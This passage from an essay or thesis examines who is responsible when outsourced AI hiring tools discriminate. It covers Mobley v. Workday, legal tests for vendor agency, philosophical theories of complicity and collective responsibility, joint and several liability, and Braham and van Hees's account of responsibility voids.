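American courts are testing the vendor view in Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says that he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies using Workday's screening software and that all of them turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, Stanford Law Review Online, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing. It says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control how applicants are sorted and rejected (BIN 1340, Dayton, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

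Mobley sued under three federal statutes, which prohibit employment discrimination based on race and sex (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act), age, and disability. He had to show why they applied to a software company that was not itself hiring. He first argued that Workday was an "employment agency", but Judge Rita Lin rejected this in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough facts to support it, according to the legal blog Law and the Workplace (2024). Mobley then argued that Workday was either an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. The agent argument has a basis in the statutes, since Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer and the other two have similar provisions.

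In July 2024 Lin allowed the case to continue on the agent theory. The law firm Seyfarth notes that she did not rule on the indirect-employer theory. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but kept the disparate impact claims, the kind that Carmen Arroyo brought against CoreLogic.

In the ruling, Lin distinguished between applying an employer's criteria and taking part in the decision. On Mobley's account, Workday's software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the employer chose the rule and the program only carried it out. Lin also drew on Williams v. City of Montgomery, a 1984 appeals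 court decision. According to Workforce Bulletin, the court held in that case that an employer's agent can be independently liable when the employer has delegated functions that employers traditionally perform. Lin found nothing in the statutes to suggest that delegating such a function to software differs from delegating it to a person.

The court denied Workday's motion to dismiss the claims based on the agent theory, so Mobley may try to prove the allegations. It did not find that Workday had discriminated. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, describes a motion to dismiss as "basically a legal 'So what?'" In such a motion, the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no claim even if every allegation were true.

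In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim. Applicants aged 40 and over can opt in, unlike in a class action, which includes members unless they opt out. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard for preliminary certification a "low bar". Mobley met it by alleging a single policy, the use of Workday's AI recommendations to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". More than 15,000 people have joined. In July 2025 Lin extended the action to products from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before, despite Workday's objection that the products ran on a separate platform.

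The most important recent ruling for the vendor view, on 22 June 2026, concerned California's employment discrimination law. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin disagreed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, because California law makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct. If that holds, a vendor could be liable even where its client is not, which is closer to how people usually think about blame. The plaintiffs did not have to live in California because they alleged that Workday designed and ran the screening from its headquarters there.

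Lin also let one plaintiff proceed with a claim that hiring tools can treat medical leave, or a pattern of treatment and recovery, as a sign of poor health. The judge removed two other additions because the plaintiffs had made them without permission: a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants, and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page reported that in early July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

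### The dispute over Workday's data

A ruling on evidence complicates the claim that the vendor knows best. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because under its standard contract the customers own that data. The judge also held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's internal bias tests because, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had to hand over certain records about its own workforce.

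A vendor may therefore know exactly how its model works without having the right to use the records that would show whom it disadvantages. It may also have tested for bias and be able to withhold the results from the people affected. The scale argument is also weaker if contracts keep clients' data apart, because the vendor then cannot look for a pattern across them. But vendors usually draft those contracts, so a vendor that could have asked for permission to test for bias and did not has a weaker excuse for its ignorance than one whose clients refused.

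The lack of data is now part of Workday's defence. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Bot Mutiny summarises its main arguments:

- Two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
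- For most of the 15,000 people in the collective, there is no evidence that the software scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained from the litigation did not include it.
- The plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because most applicants will report rejection or silence whether or not an employer uses AI. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every thirteen applications. It would be more useful to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with the AI features on and off. The argument that many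 members may never have been scored is more serious, because someone the software never assessed has no complaint against it.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantaged anyone, whether Workday was the employers' agent, or whether it is liable.

### Chang's test of decisional weight

Chang proposes a general test for when a vendor becomes an employer's agent, based on how much "decisional weight" its product carries. The test produces different results for three kinds of product.

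A vendor that supplies a database of candidates with no scoring or filtering has supplied only a tool, and the employer makes every choice about whom to reject.

If the software rejects applicants before anyone at the employer has seen them, the employer has handed over the decision and the vendor is its agent. For Chang, a rejection that arrives faster than a person could have read the application is evidence that this has happened. It seems reasonable to let a lawsuit proceed on that evidence, but it would not prove at trial that the employer had handed over the decision. An employer might automatically reject everyone who says they have no driving licence. Those rejections would also be instant, but the software would only be applying the employer's rule.

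A **recommendation tool** falls between the two, and whether its vendor is an agent depends on how recruiters use it. If they treat the recommendation as one consideration among several, the vendor is not an agent. If they can overrule it but almost never do, Chang would treat it like an automatic rejection. Applicants can't see how recruiters use the tool, so Chang suggests indirect evidence, such as marketing that promises large savings in screening time, or figures showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

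The main legal difficulty is control. In the common law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under their control, but an employer cannot inspect a proprietary model or tell it how to weigh an applicant's career. A vendor could therefore argue that it is an independent contractor and outside the statute. That status usually protects the client, but here it would protect the vendor. Chang replies that the law requires only a right of control, which the principal need not exercise. An employer can cancel the contract, switch off features, audit the results and overrule individual scores. This reasoning may turn too many vendors into agents, since nearly every business customer can cancel a service or ignore its output. The stronger part of the argument is that the employer has delegated something employers normally do themselves.

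Chang also argues that recent changes in federal policy do not undermine the agent theory. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, and in January 2025 the federal employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Neither changed the words "any agent" in Title VII, and courts normally give an undefined legal term its common-law meaning. The argument is persuasive, but Lin's rulings on the agent theory are those of a single trial judge.

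A practical problem remains with recommendation tools because a vendor could sell identical software to two employers and be the agent only of the one whose recruiters never question it. The vendor might be unable to tell which employer that was. Workday similarly argues that a court could judge agency only job by job. Still, Chang's focus on practice has an advantage over relying on the contract. If only the contract mattered, a vendor could promise clients that nobody would need to read applications and escape liability by stating in the contract that the clients made the final decision.

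### How Mobley differs from CoreLogic

Judge Lin has allowed the case against Workday to proceed, while the Second Circuit cleared CoreLogic. The two results are compatible because the cases differ in several ways.

| | CoreLogic | Mobley |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes | Fair Housing Act | Federal employment statutes on race and sex, age, and disability; California employment law |
| Main question about the vendor | Did its own practice cause the denial of housing? | Did employers make it their agent by delegating part of hiring to it? |
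| Stage | Judgment after a ten-day trial, upheld on appeal | Before trial, with most facts still in dispute |
| Who set the criteria | The landlord, choosing among the vendor's categories | The vendor's software, according to the plaintiffs; the employers, according to Workday |
| Result for the vendor | Not liable | Undecided |

The stage of a case matters a great deal. The trial court's view of CoreLogic changed after it heard evidence about the landlord's control, and the same could happen in Mobley's case. In its November filings, Workday focuses on its customers' control over the features.

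CrimSAFE also shows that Chang's test and Lin's distinction can lead to different answers. The landlord had chosen which records counted, so under Lin's distinction CoreLogic resembles the maker of the spreadsheet. But the leasing agent rejected Mikhail Arroyo without seeing the record. Under Chang's test, that looks like an unreviewed recommendation, which would make CoreLogic an agent. Lin's distinction seems the better guide to blame here. A landlord that chooses the screening rule and then fails to check the results has been careless, but the rule is still the landlord's.

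At the freight company, the vendor decided what made an application "strong", and the client decided how strong an application had to be. Under Lin's distinction, the vendor took part in the decision because it supplied the criterion. Chang's test leads to the same conclusion, since the system rejected the 57-year-old woman before any recruiter saw her application.

The vendor could cite CoreLogic and argue that the client took the several steps between the vendor's work and the rejection, including raising the cut-off. But if the labels had tracked ability, the applicant would have passed even the higher cut-off. CoreLogic also gave its client accurate information about a real criminal charge, whereas this vendor provided a misleading measure of how well people could do the job.

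The answer would change if the freight company had written the labelling instructions and the vendor had only trained a model to follow them. The vendor would then be much closer to CoreLogic's position, because the client would have chosen the criterion. The vendor might still be at fault if it could see what the instructions were likely to do and said nothing.

### Whether toolmakers make decisions

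Workday relies on a sound principle when it describes itself as a vendor that made no decisions. The maker of a tool does not decide how people use it. Chang accepts this principle for some AI products, citing Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation case that OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question and recognised within about ninety minutes that the answer was false. On Chang's reading, the journalist chose the prompt and judged the result, so nobody had delegated a decision to OpenAI. Chang says the same of a company that publishes a model's weights for an employer to run by itself, because the employer has not asked the company to act on its behalf.

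A hiring score is different because it contains a judgement about what makes a good applicant. The freight company's vendor decided how the system would treat people with careers like the 57-year-old woman's, although it never considered her individually. Similarly, an examiner who writes a marking scheme is responsible if it deducts marks for correct answers, even if the examiner never marks a paper. Because the vendor supplied the standard for judging applicants, it can't rely on the toolmaker's defence, which works when the user supplies the standard.

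### The burden on the industry

Vendors can also object that liability would cripple the industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced liability as agents for decades, and their industries have survived. Chang adds that the test excludes vendors that merely supply a tool, and that vendors and clients can divide the cost by contract.

The comparison with staffing agencies is the weakest of these, because a recruiter's mistakes mostly affect one vacancy at a time, while a fault in a widely used model can produce claims from every client's applicants at once. Workday says the proposed classes would include millions of people. A large company might be able to insure against such a claim, but a small vendor with a good product might not survive it, and clients would then have fewer products to choose from.

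But excusing the vendor leaves the rejected applicants to bear the losses from a faulty system that they had no part in choosing and cannot repair. The vendor can often prevent the harm at little expense. At the freight company, a simple check for age effects would probably have been enough. This is a stronger argument for requiring vendors to run such tests than for making them pay unlimited compensation, and legislators could require the tests while capping damages.

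Holding the vendor liable would not release its clients from liability. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, advises employers that they remain the primary decision-makers in most hiring and are likely to keep being sued, even if vendors face more scrutiny.

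## The view that everyone who took part is responsible

In a 1985 article, "Sharing Responsibility", the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on that person's own act, knowledge and control. Someone else's guilt changes none of these, so it can't make the person less responsible. Zimmerman was rejecting the assumption that each harm carries a fixed amount of blame. People tend to imagine responsibility this way, as a pie that gives everyone a smaller slice when more people share it. If he is right, proof that the vendor wrote careless labelling instructions doesn't reduce what its client, the freight company, must answer for.

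### Zimmerman's argument applied to the hiring system

A recruiter would have read the 57-year-old applicant's application if the vendor's labels had not lowered her score by twelve points, or if the client had not raised the cut-off. Suppose instead that the vendor had worked carefully and that a corrupted file, which nobody could have prevented, had lowered her score by the same amount. The head of personnel would still have raised the cut-off without asking what the score measured, and seems just as blameworthy in this case. The vendor's carelessness should therefore not reduce the blame on the head of personnel.

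Zimmerman goes further and holds that when a harm needs two people's acts, each person is as responsible as someone who had caused it alone. Every cause depends on other conditions. A gunman's shot kills only if the victim has no bulletproof vest, but the missing vest does not make the gunman less guilty, and Zimmerman sees no reason why a second gunman whose bullet is also needed would do so. Some philosophers accept the main argument but resist this step. They regard the missing vest as a background condition and the second bullet as a cause, so they hold each gunman only partly responsible for the death. On their view, the client and the vendor are each somewhat less responsible than a single company that had made both mistakes. But a corrupted file in place of the vendor's mistake would reduce the client's responsibility just as much, so the vendor's guilt still does not excuse the client.

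A second applicant's case is simpler. Because of the vendor's labels, a man of sixty-one scores 55, below even the default cut-off. The client has also set the system to reject anyone who left school before 1985. Either the labels or the client's rule would have been enough to reject him, so both companies seem fully responsible.

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that gives a different answer. It sets a party's degree of responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party's act. The woman's rejection already depends on each company's act, so N is 0 and both companies score 1. In the man's case, one barrier would have to be removed before the other made any difference, so N is 1 and each company scores ½. The measure helps identify which single correction would have prevented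 a harm. It works less well as a measure of blame, because the vendor could halve its score by finding a client that also discriminates.

The vendor is not excused much by the fact that the client raised the cut-off after the vendor had finished. Courts often treat a later person's free choice as relieving an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility, and the first-step rule that cleared CoreLogic has a similar effect. But in a second article from 1985, Zimmerman argued that there is nothing special about a later person's choice. The real excuse may be that other people's conduct is often hard to foresee or control, and this vendor could expect the client to adjust the cut-off because it had built it as an adjustable setting.

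### Complicity with and without a shared purpose

Zimmerman's argument applies to people who are already responsible, but it does not determine who in a long chain is responsible. Two common assumptions would exclude most people in the chain. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk by the legal philosopher, people assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could control whether it happened. A worker who labelled a few hundred of the 40,000 applications can probably say that neither was true. If everyone in a group can say the same, the group can do serious harm without anyone being accountable for it.

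In *Complicity: Ethics and Law for a Collective Age* (2000), Kutz argues that people are accountable for what they intentionally take part in, even if they were unenthusiastic or their own part made no difference. Kutz's dissertation, *Complicity* (1996), criticized existing theories for taking wholehearted commitment to a group as their model, when serious collective harms mostly involve distant or marginal contributors.

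*Kutz (2000) Complicity (3) Acting Together* (Soyo_Kim, 2025), a set of reading notes, reproduces one of Kutz's examples. Two partners plan a bank robbery. One recruits a driver, who knows that there will be a robbery but not that the target is a bank. The other buys a shotgun from a dealer who neglects to check the buyer's police record. The robbers kill a guard. If intentional participation is the test of responsibility, the driver is responsible along with the robbers. The dealer carelessly made the crime possible but did not take part in the robbery.

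Robbery is wrong from the start, but the freight company was trying to hire people faster, which is not wrong in itself. Kutz's account therefore covers the hiring case only if people who join an innocent project are also responsible for the harm it causes along the way. That seems right for someone who can see the project going wrong, but harsh for someone who left before anybody wrote the labelling instructions.

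A related difficulty is that the wrong may exist only at the level of the group. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, gives the example of genocide, which seems to be a different wrong from the individual murders that make it up. Lawson starts from Kutz's principle and argues for expanding it. The hiring case is far milder but has the same structure, since a recruiter could perhaps defend any one rejection but not the pattern across several hundred.

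In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) define complicity more narrowly, as contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are all principals, and each bears full responsibility. An accomplice plays a secondary part, which must at least potentially help to cause the wrong. Unlike Kutz, Lepora and Goodin do not require the accomplice to join in a shared activity, only to contribute knowingly.

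How much an accomplice is to blame depends, for Lepora and Goodin, on the badness of the main wrong, the accomplice's responsibility for contributing, the size of the contribution, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The notes *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* give this as a formula:

**Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)**

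Responsibility here depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew that the act they contributed to was wrong. Contribution depends on factors such as how central the person's part was, how close it was to the harm, and whether anyone could reverse it. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint is complicit but not to blame, because the teller did not act voluntarily. The responsibility factor is therefore zero, which makes both terms zero.

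The table applies the formula to the hiring system, using invented values between 0 and 1. Badness is 0.5 throughout, and shared purpose is 0 because nobody wanted to exclude older applicants.

| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller who follows the instructions | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Labeller who notices the pattern but needs the work | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Vendor's engineer who never checks for age effects | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
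| Vendor's engineer who sees that long careers lower the score and keeps quiet | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The values are guesses, so only their order matters. The silent engineer is clearly an accomplice, the first labeller hardly qualifies as one, and the engineer who never checked is better described as negligent. The formula's second term oddly leaves out badness, so sharing a petty thief's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's.

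The table leaves out the client's head of personnel because this manager is closer to a principal than to an accomplice. The manager started the project, raised the cut-off and let the rejections go out unread. If the manager learned of the age effect and kept the system running, ignorance would not be an excuse either.

### When a company is an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation, like a person, can be an agent if it has procedures for forming judgements and goals and for acting on them. Certain voting paradoxes show that its judgements can differ from those of its members. List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, has the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and controls which one it takes. The freight company meets these conditions because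 it could choose how to hire, examine whom it was rejecting, and lower the cut-off.

Pettit's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found failures in design, monitoring and safety procedures, and a series of earlier incidents with open doors. The manslaughter case against seven senior employees collapsed because communication inside the company was so poor that prosecutors could not prove the defendants had known about the earlier incidents. The company's disorder thus helped its managers' defence, which is a good reason to hold the company responsible as well. Some of the managers may still have been at fault for letting communication get so bad.

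The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes two kinds of critics of this view. Some doubt that a group can be a moral agent distinct from its members, and others think collective responsibility is unfair to individuals. Porter and colleagues avoid the first dispute by using a weak version of corporate agency, in which blaming a company means blaming people in it.

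Even if companies are agents, a client and a vendor joined only by a contract usually do not form a third agent. Each has its own board, accounts and aims. The contract sets out what each must deliver, but no single body gathers evidence and makes decisions for both. At the freight company, the client assumed that the vendor would look for age effects, the vendor assumed that the client would handle employment law, and nobody had the job of comparing those assumptions. The project is therefore not an additional party that can be blamed. A joint venture might be different if its steering committee could inspect the results, rewrite the specification and stop the system.

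*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap created by AI always reduces to one of two older problems, many hands or collective agency. An ordinary outsourcing contract would usually raise the problem of many hands, with companies among the participants.

### Military contractors and the reach of group agency

Autonomous weapons are a harder test, because armies and their contractors work together for decades. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, argues that individuals are sometimes, but not always, responsible for what such weapons do. Taylor proposes assigning responsibility to the group agents within the military-industrial complex and to the complex as a whole. This might close the gap in responsibility, or at least reduce its harmful effects.

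The first part of the proposal fits List and Pettit's account well, since an arms manufacturer is as much an agent as a freight company. It is doubtful that the complex as a whole is an agent, because nobody runs it. Taylor also borrows List and Pettit's idea that it can make sense to hold a group responsible before it is fully an agent if doing so pushes it to become one. Parents treat children this way when they blame them for a broken toy. To become an agent, the complex would have to reorganise so that somebody could answer for the whole. A client and a vendor could do something similar by setting up a joint review board, but until they do, blaming the pair adds little to blaming each company.

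Taylor has since become less hopeful about AI in general, arguing that existing models of collective responsibility either do not fit the cases or leave many of the problems caused by a responsibility gap unsolved. Wood (2024) replied that in nearly all military cases some person is plainly responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon. Wood's point also applies to hiring, where somebody at the freight company decided to switch the system on, but it does not show that this person is to blame for every later error.

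### Floridi's responsibility without fault

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) considers harms that arise even though each contribution was morally neutral. Nobody intended these harms, so no one is responsible under a theory that requires bad intentions. Floridi proposes assigning full responsibility to every agent in the network that caused the harm, whether or not anyone was at fault. An agent that can show it was not involved is exempt, and others may deserve a smaller share.

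Floridi models his procedure on back propagation, which trains a neural network by sending its error backwards and adjusting the connections that produced it. The procedure is to identify the harmful outcome, find the network that caused it, make each agent in it "equally and maximally responsible", correct the outcome, and repeat until the result is acceptable. The adjustments are made through laws, codes of conduct and incentives. Everyone must know the rule in advance, because agents who expect to answer for the result have a reason to restrain one another.

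Two Dutch Supreme Court rulings illustrate when the default should apply. In 1948, the court held all three cyclists in a case fully responsible for riding side by side when traffic rules allowed only two, since any of them could easily have corrected the violation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored alongside three others on a river where the limit was three. The court held only the fourth responsible, because moving would have been much harder for the others.

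The rulings are more useful for outsourcing than the general rule. The client could have read some rejected applications and the vendor could have run an age test, so both are like the cyclists. The labeller is more like a boat hemmed in by others, and so is a model provider that has never heard of the project, unless it ignored a known defect.

Floridi admits that responsibility without fault can be unfair, but replies that some of this unfairness is tragic and that advance notice reduces the rest. Notice matters a great deal because a vendor that learns of the rule only after a lawsuit has had no chance to adapt, whereas Dutch cyclists could know the rule before they set off. Floridi also says that the aim is not to punish, which makes this responsibility closer to a duty to repair and prevent harm than to ordinary blame. Read that way, the proposal is reasonable, but it gives no reason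 to think the labeller did anything wrong.

### Joint and several liability

Under the long-standing legal rule of joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of the parties liable for the same harm, and the party that pays can then seek a contribution from the others. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share.

Suppose a court awards the rejected applicant $100,000 and assigns 70% of the loss to the vendor and 30% to the client. The vendor is insolvent and can pay five cents of every dollar it owes.

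| | Joint and several | Several only |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant receives from client | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Applicant receives from vendor | $0 | $3,500 |
| Client recovers from vendor | $3,500 | $0 |
| Client's final cost | $96,500 | $30,000 |
| Applicant's unpaid loss | $0 | $66,500 |

The vendor pays $3,500 either way. The choice of rule decides whether the client or the applicant bears the missing $66,500.

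Unlike blame, compensation is a fixed sum, and the applicant cannot collect it twice. The percentages divide that sum among the companies and need not measure how blameworthy each one was. The rule also applies only to parties that are already liable, so it does not make everyone who took part pay. The labeller would owe nothing unless the applicant could first establish a claim against it.

A client that is 30% at fault can fairly complain about paying almost the whole award, but it chose the vendor and could have checked the vendor's finances or required insurance, while the applicant could do neither. This answer is weaker when a party is only 2% at fault but is the only one with money. Many American states have abolished or limited the rule, and some keep it only for defendants above a certain share of fault.

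### Blame for everyone and action by no one

If twelve people are responsible for fixing a problem, each may wait for the others to act. Floridi predicts instead that the more people who will be held responsible for a harm, the more likely it is that one of them will call for caution. Either could happen, and some developers already regard harms elsewhere in the chain as somebody else's concern. A better reply to the worry about waiting is that people who share responsibility can still give particular tasks to particular people. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, for whom shared responsibility includes making sure that someone assigns the tasks. The freight company and its vendor could name one person to test for age effects, and everyone who knew that the test had not happened would still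 be responsible for keeping quiet.

Holding everyone responsible can also put the most blame on those least able to refuse it. Floridi concedes that a successful executive can challenge an immoral policy, or resign over it, more easily than a young employee can. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* gives the example of a drone that, while clearing a room, mistakes a person for a combatant and kills them in a split second. The commander often could not have stepped in, so it would be unfair to hold them fully responsible. A theory that holds everyone responsible does not prevent this unfairness if investigators stop at the first person they find.

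Buddeberg argues that how much responsibility a person shares depends on their power to act. The political theorist Iris Marion Young, on whom Buddeberg also draws, developed a similar idea from the exploitation of workers in supply chains. Young thought that, besides looking for culprits, we should recognise a shared responsibility among everyone whose actions help sustain an injustice, including those who plead ignorance, their employer's orders or their own powerlessness. This responsibility concerns what people should do next, which can differ greatly from one person to another. The vendor might have to retrain the model, and the client might have to reconsider every applicant it rejected. The labeller might only have to tell an investigator truthfully, when asked, what the instructions were.

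## The view that sometimes nobody is responsible

Holding everyone who took part responsible makes sense only if at least some of them did something wrong. Some philosophers think a group can do harm even when each member acts acceptably. Van de Poel and colleagues define the problem of many hands as a situation in which a collective is responsible for an outcome but no individual in it is. This differs from Thompson's version, in which the difficulty is identifying the responsible people among many officials.

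A client and a vendor joined only by a contract do not usually form a group agent, but they may still count as a collective that can be held responsible, because van de Poel and colleagues define a collective broadly. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their definition includes "occasional" collections of people who share no aim but whom we could reasonably expect to organise themselves to avoid a harm. The freight company, its vendor and the subcontractor fit that description. Van de Poel and colleagues also distinguish five senses of responsibility and describe a version of the problem of many hands for each, so someone may have to pay even when nobody is to blame.

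In an example from TU Delft's engineering course material *The Problem of Many Hands*, the client is the director of a fire brigade, who hires a designer. The firefighters' outfits use a promising new material that turns out to cause cancer when it touches washing powder, and the employee who cleans the outfits dies. The course material concludes that none of the four people involved is responsible. This seems too quick, because people wash firefighters' clothes and somebody could have tested the material with washing powder. Nobody is responsible only if no competent person would have thought of that test.

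### The conditions for a void

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), define voids precisely. On their account, a person is responsible for some feature of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- the person can act intentionally, plan, and tell right from wrong;
- the person's conduct helped to cause that feature;
- the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a cause of it.

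The last condition does not require that the person could have prevented the outcome. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, an earlier draft paper by Braham and van Hees (2009), imagines two snipers who fire at the same victim. The second was going to shoot whatever happened, so the first could not have saved the victim. The first is still responsible, because that sniper could have held fire and not been a cause of the death.

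The causal and avoidance conditions can also be written in symbols. Let A be the feature in question, such as "the system goes live", and suppose that person *i* makes choice *s*. For any group T of the people involved, let O(T) be the set of outcomes that remain possible once the members of T have made their actual choices. Let ρ(*s*) be the probability, given what *i* believes about the others, that choosing *s* will not make *i* a cause of A. Braham and van Hees call this the "avoidance potential" of the choice. Then *i* is responsible for A if:

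1. *i* belongs to some group T for which O(T) ⊆ A but O(T − *i*) ⊄ A;
2. *i* had a reasonable alternative *s*′ for which ρ(*s*′) > ρ(*s*).

The first line means that the group's choices guarantee A but would not guarantee it without *i*'s choice. Porter and colleagues use the same causal test. A void occurs when the outcome has feature A and nobody meets both conditions.

### A release that every party opposes

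In Philip Pettit's best-known example of a responsibility void, three employees must decide whether to accept a pay cut to fund a safety device. They hold separate votes on whether the danger is real, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable. A majority answers yes to each question, although each employee opposes the pay cut.

The same thing can happen when companies decide whether to release an AI system. Suppose the vendor has repaired the freight company's hiring system, and the two companies form a panel with an outside tester to decide whether to switch it on again. They will do so if a majority of the panel answers yes to each of three questions.

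| | Do the scores track ability? | Does it treat older applicants fairly? | Will recruiters catch serious errors? | Do all three conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vendor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside tester | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

The rules leave out the question in the last column, so the system goes live. The tester was right, and the system again rejects qualified older applicants. Each party can truthfully say that it thought the system was unfit for release and that it answered every question honestly. In the pay cut case, Pettit thought outsiders could blame only the group as a whole.

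All three parties helped to cause the release, because no two of them had cast enough yes votes to guarantee it. Whether they are responsible depends on what else they could have done. Suppose the client thought every combination of the others' answers equally likely. Each of the others has eight possible sets of answers, which makes 64 combinations. If the client answers honestly, the system goes live in nine of them. In one of those nine, the other two say yes to everything and would have released the system anyway, so the client is a cause in eight. The client is not a cause in the remaining 56, so an honest vote has an avoidance potential of 56/64, or 0.875. Saying no to every question can never help to cause a release, so its avoidance potential is 1. By symmetry, the figures are the same for the vendor and the tester.

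Each party could therefore have done better by lying about two of the three questions. If it was reasonable to demand this, all three are responsible; otherwise, nobody is. In 2009 Braham and van Hees left the matter open, noting that we may be reluctant to expect experts to give false answers on questions of fact. By 2018 they considered such strategic voting a reasonable alternative. Their earlier doubt fits a safety panel better, because a tester who reports good scores as bad is of little use.

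But each party also had honest alternatives, such as telling the others that it opposed the release or asking for a final vote on whether all three conditions held. If the rules allowed this, each party had a reasonable way to avoid causing the release and shares responsibility for it. Otherwise, the panel's members may have an excuse, but whoever wrote the rules has to explain them.

The yes votes on age also need examining, because age was the condition that failed. Braham and van Hees mention a reply to Pettit in which Frank Hindriks argues that people can be answerable for their mistaken beliefs. The client and the vendor made an honest mistake if they had studied a careful test and drawn the wrong conclusion. But if they voted yes because somebody else was handling age, they were negligent, and the voting paradox does not excuse them.

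Allowing false votes would not remove every void. Suppose a panel votes only on whether the raw scores mark down older applicants and whether the system adds points to correct for age. The system should go live if both answers are yes or both are no. A party that wants to stop the release but has no idea of the others' views cannot tell which way to vote, because a no to the first question may block the release or permit it, depending on how the others answer the second. A party that could estimate the odds might still find a better vote, and a panel that talked before voting would avoid the problem.

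### Why avoiding voids means dividing responsibility

Braham and van Hees also prove a general result. They consider three properties that a way of making decisions might have:

- **No dictator.** No single person can force every possible outcome.
- **No voids.** Someone is responsible for every feature of the outcome.
- **No fragmentation.** Everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for the same features.

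No procedure has all three properties when there are at least three possible outcomes, such as release, delay and cancellation. The proof assumes a procedure without voids or fragmentation, so that anyone responsible for one feature of an outcome is responsible for all of them. If everybody does all they can to bring about a release, nobody can be responsible for a failure to release, so the release must happen, which means the whole group can force it. Braham and van Hees then show that the smallest group able to force it has one member, and that the same person can force every other outcome too.

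One of their examples of fragmentation is a hiring committee split evenly between Ben, Alice and Charlie, where the chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben. Ben and Alice work on the theory of voting, and Charlie does not. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the choice of a voting theorist but not for the choice of a man, while the member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the choice of a man but not of a voting theorist.

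Most outsourced projects have no dictator, so they must risk either voids or fragmentation. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation, because voids would excuse culpable managers after disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. Their preference seems right for the hiring system, where the client can answer for the cut-off and the vendor for the labels, although they can then argue at length about whose part mattered more. The theorem also shows only that some combination of choices leads to a void or to fragmentation, not how often this happens.

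Braham and van Hees once argued that responsibility voids are unlikely in committees, but they concede that the argument is not very convincing elsewhere. Their example is two friends who have forgotten to agree on a meeting place. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central, and neither had a better choice. Work between companies is more like this example than like a committee. A client and a vendor might each choose a sensible way to record dates of birth, then find that their systems misread each other's dates. But the friends could have agreed on a place beforehand, and companies have even less excuse for not agreeing on such details, because they have a contract and can call each other.

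### The responsibility gap in machine learning

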